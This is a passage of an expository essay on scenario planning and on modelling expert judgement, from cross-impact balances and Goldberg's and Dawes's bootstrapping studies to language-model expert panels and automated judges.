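| Low price, high acceptance | −2 | +2 | No |
| Low price, low acceptance | +2 | −2 | No |

These judgements describe a cycle. The public accepts a high price until it takes effect. Acceptance then falls, the government cuts the price, acceptance recovers, and the government raises the price again.

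Suppose the experts change their minds and decide that a high carbon price raises acceptance and a low one lowers it, perhaps because the government will pay the revenue back to households. The four scores in the bottom half of the first table change sign, and so do the four sums for acceptance in the second. Two scenarios now pass, one with both descriptors high and one with both low. This one judgement about voters determines whether the managers see a stable future with a high carbon price.

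The choice of descriptors also matters. European climate law, which can be strict or lax, could be added to the example with the original scores. The experts think strict law strongly supports a high price (+3) and strongly hinders a low one (−3), that lax law has no effect, and that nothing in the city's politics affects European law. With strict law and low acceptance, the high price now gets −2 + 3 = +1 and the low price gets +2 − 3 = −1. The high price therefore passes even though people dislike it, and low acceptance passes because the price is high. Of the eight possible scenarios, only this one is consistent. The managers would see a single future, with an expensive gas plant in it, and would probably buy the heat pumps.

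In each version the computer calculated correctly, but the experts' judgements had largely determined the answer beforehand. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) lists as a limitation that CIB studies people's mental models of reality, not reality itself. Its advantage over an ordinary workshop is that the experts have to write their judgements down, so a manager who doubts the score for voters can change it and see the effect on the result.

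### What can go wrong with scenarios

Ross and Ross note that scenario builders rely on small, hand-picked groups of experts, and that a consensus can reflect the majority or one dominant person while dissent goes unrecorded. A large CIB study also takes a lot of the experts' time, since a panel has to consider 1,890 separate scores for 15 descriptors with three states each.

Scenarios can also mislead readers, because detail makes a story more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. Both events together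 can't be more likely than the suspension alone, yet the second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, at 0.47% against 0.14%. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

A planning scenario is a conjunction of many events. If a story has five events and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 33% chance of coming true. Each added event makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true in full. Scenario planners usually answer, fairly, that they only intend a scenario to be plausible and don't rank scenarios by probability. But the heating company's managers still have to judge whether p is above or below one third, and a vivid account of a high-price future could easily raise their estimate.

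Converting a scenario's story into numbers is also imprecise. The carbon price in a scenario may be "high", but an energy model needs a figure, and €120 and €250 a tonne could both qualify. Ross and Ross report that this conversion still depends heavily on how the modeller interprets the story. Two modellers could therefore start from the same consistent scenario and reach opposite conclusions about the gas plant.

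There is little evidence on whether people who use scenarios make better decisions. Planners hope that scenarios will stop people from considering only familiar futures or sticking to their first assumption, but Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed. Simpson argues against judging decisions by their results, because a good decision can turn out badly through luck. Asking the participants also has problems. In a pilot experiment, Simpson gave 66 students in eight groups an invented problem about HIV in a prison and assigned a facilitator to half the groups. Students with a facilitator were more likely to feel that they could solve the problem and that everyone had contributed, but not significantly more likely to say that their group had concentrated or reviewed its work. Simpson suspected that the facilitators had mainly made people feel better about the discussion.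 The experiment tested facilitators rather than scenarios, but participants' satisfaction is similarly weak evidence that a scenario workshop improved their decisions.

### Automating the search

Abdelwahed and colleagues' program, Polyscene, constructs scenarios automatically from a model of the situation that analysts write. The analysts list the events that could happen, what each event requires and what it changes. They also state what each actor wants and which outcomes the organisation cares about. Polyscene then searches for every outcome that can be reached within a limited number of events and returns one story for each.

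Polyscene rejects stories that break certain rules. In a simplified version of the Shell exercise, for example, it rejects a story in which the oil cartel splits up while its embargo stays in force. It also rejects stories in which an actor does something for no reason, stories that leave the organisation's concerns unchanged, and stories that end exactly as the organisation already expected. It doesn't rank the remaining stories by likelihood, so it doesn't favour familiar futures over strange ones.

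The team tried Polyscene on China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as they stood on 1 January 2021. With a limit of five events, it returned eight outcomes, which together included wars between five of the 15 possible pairs of countries. By 1 January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs had. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three that fought about 2% of the time.

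Random choice is an easy standard to beat, though. The starting data already classed Iran as hostile to Israel, Ukraine and the United States, so anyone who listed the hostile pairs would have found two of the three wars. The team also built the model after the events, and presents the comparison as an illustration rather than an independent test. Hindsight is easier to see in a second case study, on shipping. One of its four locations is the port of Baltimore, where a ship brought down a bridge in 2024, but which an analyst in January 2021 would have had little reason to choose.

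The shipping results also include a correct outcome with the wrong cause. In late 2023 container lines began avoiding the Suez Canal because of attacks on ships in the Red Sea. Polyscene's set included such a diversion, but in its story the ships diverted because the canal was blocked. Polyscene missed the European factory stoppages of January 2024 because reaching a stoppage took more than the five events allowed in a story. A larger limit would allow longer stories. During a drought at Panama, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo overland by rail. Polyscene could not have found that response because its model contained no railway, and only an analyst can add one.

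### Simulated panels

Ross and Ross automate the part that Polyscene leaves to people. They had a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The experts covered policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. Ross and Ross instructed them to argue and not to agree too quickly, but to reach one answer on each item. The simulated panel chose 15 descriptors with three states each and supplied all the scores, each with a confidence level from 1 to 5.

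The researchers then ran a version of CIB 10,000 times, varying the scores at random, and by more where the simulated experts were less confident. Each run produced a pathway, a series of scenarios at five-year intervals. Next, the language model played ten stakeholders, such as industry, consumers and environmental groups, who compared four of the pathways and agreed on one. Finally, it played three modelling experts, who turned that pathway into numbers.

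A human panel is slow and expensive, and many poorer countries can't afford one. Ross and Ross say their method can produce new scenarios in days instead of months. The method also lets a user change the panel's members and see whether the result changes. The model's discussions left a transcript of more than 250,000 words, so a critic can look up the stated reason for any score, which is rarely possible with a human workshop. People can also correct any stage, although nobody did in the German example.

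The random variations tested whether the pathways would survive small errors in the scores, but could not show whether the scores were right. In the heating company's example, the result changed when one score went from −2 to +2. If the simulated experts had been very confident of the wrong sign, the random variations would almost never have corrected it. Simulated experts also carried out the review that checked whether the final numbers were plausible. Ross and Ross did not collect scores from human experts to compare with the simulated experts' scores.

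Some of the results also came from choices in the setup. The chosen pathway reaches a level of emissions in line with net zero, but the stakeholders were under instructions to prefer such pathways and to justify any exception. The carbon price stays flat until 2040 and then jumps in 2045, because the method gives each state a fixed number and the policy descriptor changed state that year. Public acceptance falls in the last five years because the simulated panel had decided that it should change at random between periods. Ross and Ross say that the fall has nothing to do with the higher price, so it does not reflect the feedback from price to acceptance on which the heating company's scenarios depended.

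*Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (Zeng, Voinov and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated experts differently. AI agents playing stakeholders agree on a decision, then other agents playing experts search for evidence and work out its effects over a period such as five years. The next round starts from these results. The team applied the system to the Dutch nitrogen crisis, a dispute over how to cut nitrogen pollution, and produced two pathways from 2026 to 2041. Both assume that few people accept the policies. The team evaluated the pathways for logical coherence and quality, but a coherent pathway can still rest on a wrong assumption about public acceptance.

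Both systems resemble decision support because a person receives scenarios and can decide what to do about them. But the scores in Ross and Ross's matrix come from asking a language model what a panel of experts would say, which makes the panel a judgement model. The ten simulated stakeholders also model the choice between pathways. If the heating company used such a system, its managers would still choose between gas and heat pumps, but a model would have judged how voters react to a carbon price. The company would have to ask experts to find out whether their judgement matched the model's.

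## Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

If the heating company did ask its experts, and the model's scores matched theirs closely, the model could still be more accurate than the experts. Psychologists worked out why in the 1960s. An expert who sees the same case twice often gives two different answers. A model of her judgement removes that inconsistency, which alone can make it more accurate than she is. This is the best argument for direct modelling, because the model's builders don't need to know how any past case turned out.

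### Formulas against clinicians

The argument grew out of the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas had predicted the same things, such as how a patient would respond to treatment. In every study, the formula was at least as accurate as the clinicians. By 1986 he counted about 90 such studies, and barely half a dozen favoured the clinicians even weakly.

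Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, restate Meehl's two main rules for a fair comparison between an expert and a formula. Both must have the same information, and the formula must not get credit for fitting chance patterns in one sample, so it usually has to be tested on new cases. The medical studies they knew of in which experts did better broke the first rule. In one, a critical care doctor predicted better than a scoring system, but the doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories. People can also notice a rare, decisive fact that no formula includes (a broken-leg case).

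Meehl's formulas were outcome models, so someone had to collect the outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked what could be done without them. He imagined a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide, but only occasionally learns what happened to them. The psychologist has probably learned something from experience, but he also gets bored, tired and distracted, so he would rate the same caller differently on different days. This random variation can only make his ratings less accurate. Goldberg argued that a model of his ratings could remove it without any data on what happened to the callers.

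To build the model, researchers ask the psychologist to rate a set of callers described by numerical cues, such as age and number of previous attempts. Linear regression then finds a weight for each cue so that the weighted sum matches his ratings as closely as possible. The researchers apply these weights to new callers and use the results in place of his ratings. This is called judgemental bootstrapping. It is unrelated to bootstrapping in statistics, which is a resampling method.

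The idea of modelling a judge this way is older than the research on clinicians. Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested in 1923 that linear models could show "what is on the corn judge's mind". In 1966 the psychologists Dudycha and Naylor, whom Goldberg quotes, went further and wrote that once researchers have extracted a person's strategy, "the human should be removed from the system and replaced by his own strategy".

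### The lens model equation

Whether the model improves on the judge depends on what it leaves out. Hammond, Hursch and Todd published an equation for analysing this in 1964, and Tucker rewrote it the same year in the form researchers still use. The equation compares two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the outcome and the other predicting the judge's judgements.

Take an admissions tutor who rates applicants from their exam results, school grades and references, and whose ratings we can later compare with the students' final marks. The equation is

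r<sub>a</sub> = G·R<sub>e</sub>·R<sub>s</sub> + C·√(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²)·√(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

Every letter in it is a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two things rise and fall together:

- r<sub>a</sub>, achievement, is the correlation between the tutor's ratings and the final marks.
- R<sub>e</sub>, predictability, is the correlation between the final marks and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them.
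- R<sub>s</sub>, consistency, is the correlation between the tutor's ratings and the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces them.
- G, matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the tutor weights the cues roughly as she should.
- C is the correlation between the part of the marks that the first sum misses and the part of the ratings that the second sum misses.

The derivation takes only a few steps. Put the marks (Y<sub>e</sub>) and the ratings (Y<sub>s</sub>) on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that their covariance equals their correlation. Regression splits each into a weighted sum of cues, Ŷ, and a remainder, ε:

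Y<sub>e</sub> = Ŷ<sub>e</sub> + ε<sub>e</sub> and Y<sub>s</sub> = Ŷ<sub>s</sub> + ε<sub>s</sub>

The covariance of the marks and the ratings therefore has four parts. Regression always leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every cue, and so with any weighted sum of the cues, which makes two of the four parts zero:

r<sub>a</sub> = cov(Ŷ<sub>e</sub>, Ŷ<sub>s</sub>) + cov(ε<sub>e</sub>, ε<sub>s</sub>)

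The weighted sums have standard deviations R<sub>e</sub> and R<sub>s</sub>. The covariance of two variables is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so the first part is G·R<sub>e</sub>·R<sub>s</sub>. The remainders have standard deviations √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) and √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²), which give the second part by the same rule.

A model of the tutor keeps Ŷ<sub>s</sub> and throws ε<sub>s</sub> away. Its covariance with the marks is G·R<sub>e</sub>·R<sub>s</sub>, and dividing by its standard deviation, R<sub>s</sub>, gives its accuracy:

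r<sub>m</sub> = G·R<sub>e</sub>

Suppose G, R<sub>e</sub> and R<sub>s</sub> are all 0.8 and C is zero. The tutor's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, and the model's is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If ratings and marks both follow a bell curve, the tutor would order about 67 of every 100 random pairs of students correctly, and the model about 72.

C is positive if what the model discards includes knowledge that helps the tutor predict, and zero if it is all error. For example, she may have noticed that one applicant earned her grades while nursing a sick parent, which nobody coded as a cue. Or she may care about the reference only when exam results are borderline, a rule that a weighted sum can't express. In this example, such knowledge adds C × 0.6 × 0.6 to her score. She needs another 0.128 to match the model, which requires a C of about 0.36. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in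 Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average C of 0.08. At that value the tutor would score 0.54, still well below her model.

The name "consistency" for R<sub>s</sub> is a little misleading, because a tutor who always followed the same complicated rule would also get a low value. The equation shows whether the remainder helped the tutor predict, but not how much of it is carelessness and how much is a rule that the regression missed.

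The equation also implies that, because G can't exceed 1, a linear model of the tutor can't be more accurate than the best linear model of the outcome using the same cues, whose accuracy is R<sub>e</sub>. If she weights the cues badly, the model of her judgements will reproduce those bad weights.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

Goldberg tested the idea on data that Meehl had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics. The 861 patients had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that produces 11 scores, and each had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience rated how psychotic each patient seemed from the scores alone. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the pattern across the scores mattered more than the individual scores. If they were right, a weighted sum of the scores should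 do badly.

The models did slightly better than the clinicians. The clinicians' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models. Twenty-five of the 29 models beat the clinician they copied (26 in a later summary by Dawes), and the other four were worse by no more than about 0.01. The advantage was smaller on new cases, but when Goldberg fitted each model to only a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the model still beat the clinician in 72% of the comparisons.

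The lens model equation explains why the gain was so small. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, R<sub>e</sub> 0.46, R<sub>s</sub> 0.77 and C 0.08. Perfect consistency alone would have raised accuracy by about 0.07, but the model omitted knowledge that contributed almost 0.05 to the clinician's accuracy.

Averaging the clinicians' ratings worked better than modelling one clinician. The mean rating of all 29 had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, because their random errors partly cancelled out. A model of this mean rating did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed some of the inconsistency and the model still lost whatever the clinicians knew that a weighted sum couldn't capture. Few hospitals could get 29 opinions on every patient, and Goldberg suggested using the model of the group as a cheap substitute.

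He also considered which judge to model if there is only time for one. The best model scored 0.43, far above the average, but without outcomes nobody can tell which judge will produce it. Judges' consistency had no relationship to accuracy, so it doesn't help with the choice. Models of clinicians who usually agreed with the group did about as well as the group, while models of those who often disagreed with it did either much better or much worse. Choosing someone close to the consensus is therefore safer, but it gives up the chance of copying an exceptional expert.

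### Weights drawn at random

Goldberg's explanation was that the model keeps the expert's sound policy and removes the noise. Dawes (1979) pointed out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that nobody had checked whether the policy was sound. If the expert's weights hold real expertise, they should beat random ones. To test this, he and Bernard Corrigan put the cues on a common scale, chose the direction of each one (higher test scores are good, for example), and drew the size of its weight at random. They built 10,000 such models for each task and averaged their accuracy.

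| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Outcome model on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students predicting graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students predicting the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon admissions committee, against later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

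The models of the judges did better than the judges in every row, as Goldberg would have predicted. But random weights did about as well as the judges' weights on diagnosis and on the Illinois predictions, and better on the other two tasks. Equal weights did better than random weights on every task. The outcome models did better than the models of the judges on every task, and better than random weights on all but the last, where the two were almost equal. The last row is weaker evidence than the others, because only 23 students had comparable committee ratings and all had been good enough to get in.

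Random weights do well because a weighted sum changes surprisingly little when its weights change, unless a weight has the wrong sign or a cue is missing. If one judge scores two uncorrelated cues as X + 2Y and another scores them as 2X + Y, their totals still have a correlation of 0.80. If the cues themselves have a correlation of 0.5, as school grades and test scores might, this rises to 0.93.

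Equal weights beat random ones for the same reason that 29 clinicians together beat one. Averaging thousands of random models produces roughly equal weights, and their individual errors cancel out. Equal weights can even beat an outcome model when there are few cases to learn from. Dawes says that regression needs at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal ones. The outcome model won easily on the diagnosis task, which had 861 patients and 11 cues, but lost to equal weights on the grades task, which had 90 students and ten cues.

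The clinicians' weights added almost nothing to a formula that used only the direction in which each score pointed, which casts doubt on the claim that such a model captures an expert's judgement. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding cues but bad at combining them. He and Corrigan had written that the skill lies in knowing "what variables to look at", after which a person only has to add them up.

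Choosing the cues is a large part of expertise, as a supporter of direct modelling could fairly point out. But an expert could list the cues and their directions in an afternoon, without rating hundreds of cases. Modelling the expert in detail is therefore hard to justify for a prediction made from a few well-chosen cues. It is easier to justify when the direction of a cue depends on the other cues, or when the weights express what somebody values.

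Equal weights can be useful in disputes over values too. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop people more reliably, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each aim. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each aim mattered, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the aims equally. They found a bullet that stopped people better than the existing one and caused less injury, and the city council adopted it. A model of the police chief's judgement, or of his critics' judgement, would have used one side's weights, which the other side had no reason to accept.

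Dawes kept hearing that the researchers had picked poor judges, and one university vice-president told him that better judges would surely do better. Dawes answered that only five of Goldberg's 29 clinicians had beaten equal weights, that none had beaten the outcome model, and that critics had had 25 years to produce better judges. A dean objected that a correlation of 0.4 was hardly more useful than 0.2, since "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes thought the dean was assuming that somebody could predict the rest, when much of a 20-year-old's future depends on luck.

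He also tested a formula on his own admissions committee at Oregon. A cut-off on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants whom the committee had considered and rejected, without removing anyone it had accepted. The following year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly included those below it who had some particular strength. Nobody noticed or rated any of these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. The cut-off therefore predicted the committee's rejections and could save it a lot of work. The committee's ratings don't show whether the rejected applicants would have done well.

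### Good cues and a useless verdict

A model of an expert's judgement can't correct her overall verdicts if they are wrong, even if her observations are excellent. Hillel Einhorn showed this in a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients, all of whom later died. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant and then rated the overall severity of the disease.

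The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations went in the wrong direction. But a formula that Einhorn fitted to the nine ratings and the survival times modestly predicted survival for patients whose data were not used to fit it. Dawes and colleagues point out that the pathologists' ratings contained information about survival that only the statistical combination used.

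In the equation, G was close to zero, so G·R<sub>e</sub> was too. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, calculate that replacing these pathologists with models of themselves would have changed their accuracy by −0.01. A hospital with only the slides and the overall ratings could not have discovered the problem, and even a very faithful model of the pathologists would not have helped it predict survival.

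In Pennsylvania, interviewers rated prisoners being considered for parole on matters such as the risk of future crime, and the parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of those released failed within a year, by the board's definition. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted who would fail; the largest correlation was 0.06. A formula based on facts the interviewers also had (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) did better, though its correlation of 0.22 was still poor.

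### The loan officers who beat their models

In 1976 Robert Libby reported a case in which experts were more accurate than models of their judgement. He asked 43 loan officers, from small banks in Illinois and large ones in Philadelphia, to identify the 30 of 60 firms that had gone bankrupt within three years. The officers chose the five financial ratios they would rely on. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly, compared with 72% for their models. The difference was statistically significant, and 77% of the officers were more accurate than their own model. Libby suggested that his judges were highly skilled and that bankruptcy was a more reliable outcome than a psychiatric diagnosis.

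Goldberg reanalysed the data and found that many of the ratios were badly skewed. Suppose most firms have assets worth between one and three times their liabilities, and one firm has assets worth 40 times its liabilities. A loan officer would probably regard that firm as very safe, much like one with a ratio of ten. In a linear model, the step from ten to 40 counts 30 times as much as the step from one to two, so the model represents the officer badly. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios to reduce the skew and fitted the models again, 72% of them were more accurate than the officer they copied.

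The officers and their decisions were the same in both analyses, so the choice of scale determined whether the officers or their models were more accurate. Goldberg's rescaling was legitimate, since rescaling skewed cues is ordinary good practice and he didn't need the outcomes to do it. But a model of an expert depends partly on the modeller's choices, and poor choices can make the expert look wiser than she is. Dawes added that the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly, and that only nine of the 43 officers did better.

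### How large the gain is

Two reviews have pooled the lens model studies. Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 version of *Determinants of linear judgment* covers 259 sets of conditions, or "environments", from 78 papers. Judges had an average accuracy of 0.55, and models of the judges averaged 0.64. The final version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers, so its averages may differ a little from the 2007 ones. Kaufmann and Wittmann reviewed 35 studies with 52 tasks, leaving out any in which judges learned from feedback, because they think experts rarely get much feedback in ordinary work.

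| Gain in correlation from replacing the judge with a model | Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007 version | Kaufmann and Wittmann, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 0.09 | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13) |
| Experts | 0.01 | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.10) |
| Novices | 0.11 | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |

For a judge who starts at 0.55, a gain of 0.12 would put about five more of every 100 pairs of cases in the right order, and a gain of 0.03 would put about one more. The interval for experts includes zero, so these studies can't rule out that modelling experts makes no difference or does slight harm. This uncertainty matters for direct modelling because few people would want to model a novice.

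Karelaia and Hogarth's figures may explain the difference. C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, so experts more often knew something useful that the linear model missed. The model's advantage was also smaller when judges had to work out the cues for themselves, as a doctor does at the bedside, than when researchers supplied them as numbers. Most of the evidence comes from conditions that favour the model, since only 27 of the 259 environments involved experts and 208 were laboratory studies. The review also calculated each model's accuracy with the formula G·R<sub>e</sub> instead of testing the model on new cases, which probably overstates the models' accuracy slightly.

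In a second analysis, Kaufmann and Wittmann used the 44 tasks that had enough information to estimate what the correlations would have been without measurement error and similar flaws. The gain rose to 0.23 overall, with 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices, so experts now seemed to benefit more. Kaufmann and Wittmann regard these estimates as the more accurate ones. However, the same table gives uncorrected gains of 0.13 for experts and 0.02 for novices on this smaller set of tasks, so the order had already reversed before the correction, because of the choice of tasks or the way the figures were combined. The comparison depends too much on such choices to be reliable, and Kaufmann and Wittmann say they found no clear evidence that expertise matters.

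A better test would give experts and novices the same tasks. The only such study found had two experts and two students forecast temperature and rainfall. Replacing the forecasters with models of their judgement made no difference to accuracy on any of the four tasks. Weather forecasters may be unusually good judges, and four people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

All of these figures are correlations, which are unaffected by some kinds of mistake. A surveyor who values every house £50,000 too high has the same correlation with the true prices as one who values every house correctly. A model fitted to the first surveyor's valuations would reproduce the £50,000 error.

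Hall and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Error Parsing*, therefore measured errors in the units of the task. They asked 109 people recruited online to estimate the value of used cars from either two or three facts about each one. The estimates were off by $3,542 on average with two facts and $3,998 with three, although the third fact should have helped slightly. The error from inconsistency roughly doubled, from $1,530 to $3,217, which supports Goldberg's account of why models outperform judges. But the error from weighting the facts badly was larger in both conditions, at $3,638 and $5,149. (The two kinds of error don't add up to the total because errors in opposite directions can cancel.) A model of these participants would remove their inconsistency but still weight the facts badly.

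### Bail judges

Courts offer a far larger test than clinics or banks, because American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges' decisions with a machine learning model's predictions and found that judges released many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones.

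This comparison is harder than Goldberg's, because he had a diagnosis for every patient and nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge might see two men with identical records and release one, who has a job and family in court, but jail the other, who has just threatened a witness in the corridor. If the first man behaves well, an outcome model trained only on released defendants would predict that the second was safe too. Judges may also care about things the model doesn't predict, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may reflect a different aim. Kleinberg and colleagues treat both difficulties as central to the comparison.

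Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. In the 2017 working paper, they report that this exposed a key problem: judges seem to respond to "noise" as if it were signal. If that is right, much of what makes a judge depart from her usual practice doesn't help her predict crime, and C is small. A model that followed her usual practice could then improve on her decisions, as Goldberg argued for the psychologist at the suicide prevention centre. It would still copy her consistent mistakes, such as giving too little weight to a defendant's earlier failures to appear in court.

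## Modelling experts with language models

The regressions that Goldberg and his successors fitted to experts' judgements needed numerical cues and answers, but much expert work isn't numerical. When a child tells a mathematics tutor that 6 times 9 plus 2 is 99, for example, the tutor has to decide what to say. A language model can write her reply, which a weighted sum of cues can't, because it reads and produces ordinary text. Researchers can therefore try to model experts whose work consists of explaining, assessing or weighing one person's claims against another's.

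### The knowledge that experts leave out

Before language models, people who wanted a program to do this kind of work usually had to ask experts for their rules, as the MYCIN team did with infectious disease specialists. The rules were incomplete because "we can know more than we can tell", as the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966. The tutor might explain that she works out why the child went wrong and then gives a hint, but forget to mention that she always says something encouraging first, because she no longer notices doing it. A new colleague could fill such gaps with common sense, but a program could only follow the rules it was given.

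Researchers developed better ways to question experts. Some had experts think aloud while they worked. Others used cognitive task analysis, a family of methods in which an interviewer takes an expert through particular cases and asks what she noticed and why she acted as she did. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* that these methods still depend on what the expert can put into words. Somebody also has to turn the interviews into usable rules, which can be out of date by the time they are ready.

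Studies that use language models to model experts measure different things. Some test whether a model agrees with experts, some whether it leads to better work, and some whether people would let it make a decision. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the others.

### Learning a method from tutors' replies

Cho and colleagues had a language model study what expert tutors did rather than how they described their work. They used 700 online conversations between tutors and children in the first five years of American schooling, each ending with a child's mistake. For every mistake, the data included a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. In one conversation, the problem says that Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child answers that he has ten left. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point for answering. The expert suggested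 drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

The team that collected the expert replies had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis, and summarised the tutors' method in three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. The last two steps each have about ten options, such as "provide a hint". Cho and colleagues treated these steps as the best account experts could give of their own method.

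They then gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. It produced eight steps:

1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the student's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give a corrective example.
6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check that the student has understood.
8. End with encouragement.

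GPT-4o also produced two other sets for comparison, one without seeing any conversations and one from the conversations but limited to three steps.

In a preregistered experiment, researchers recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics and split them into groups that received different guidance. Every participant replied to five mistakes made by children. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

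| Guidance | Novices | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| The experts' own three steps | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's eight steps from conversations | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices with the eight steps scored 0.52 points higher than novices with the experts' own steps, a statistically significant difference. The estimated difference between the novices with the eight steps and the experts was −0.09, but the interval is too wide (−0.78 to 0.61) to establish that the two groups performed equally well. The other two sets from GPT-4o did no better than the experts' steps. The improvement therefore depended on both giving GPT-4o the conversations and letting it choose the format.

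Most of the advantage came from caring, where the groups differed by 0.82 points. They did not differ significantly in usefulness. Under the eight steps, a tutor begins by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of this group's replies opened with a phrase such as "Great job". The interviewed experts had also mentioned encouragement, but only as one option in a long list. This weakens the claim that the model found something the experts couldn't express. The model may mainly have turned their point into an instruction a beginner could follow.

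Another test partly supports this reading. In it, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, following various kinds of guidance. It scored about as well overall with general tips on correcting students, taken from an American college's website, as it did with the eight steps. The eight steps scored 0.40 points higher on usefulness but lower on caring. The model had therefore learned something about teaching mathematics as well as a friendly tone from the conversations.

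GPT-4o's replies also scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own when it followed the eight steps. This resembles Goldberg's finding that a model can outperform the person it copies, but Goldberg had diagnoses to check against, while here GPT-4o was scoring its own replies. Cho and colleagues therefore had eight experienced tutors rate a sample of 40 replies. The tutors' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4o's, but only 0.54 for usefulness. The main results also held when the researchers used another company's model to score the replies. When they repeated the work with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, its steps led to worse replies than the experts' steps did.

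The experiment shows that the eight steps helped novices write higher-scoring replies. It did not measure whether children learned more from those replies, and praise can raise a reply's caring score without helping a child learn to subtract. It also did not test whether the model's replies matched what the experts would have said, which is the usual standard for a judgement model.

### From interviews to an automated judge

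In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) present a system that assesses how well AI models answer questions about the news. They interviewed experts and used the interviews to write standards that other people, and then a machine, could apply. They also measured agreement with experts.

They first showed senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors, answers from AI models and asked what had influenced their assessments. A small internal group turned the recurring patterns into written standards with rating scales. Other experts, most of whom hadn't helped to write the standards, then applied them to a set of answers, and a senior expert settled disagreements. With the standards now fixed, engineers built an automated judge out of language models and ordinary code, and adjusted it until it reproduced the experts' labels as closely as they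 could get it to.

The standards are quite specific. One standard sorts each source that an answer cites into six types, such as scholarly or commercial. Another flags outlets whose editors answer to a state, which includes the Russian broadcaster RT but not the BBC. The standard for neutrality depends on the question. If a user asks for an essay defending one side, a one-sided essay passes and a refusal fails.

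The team tested the judge on answers it had not used for the adjustments. Ross and Ross, by contrast, never compared their simulated energy experts with real ones.

| What the experts and the judge decided | Cases, roughly | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Judge against the settled label (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 150 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled or not | 150 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
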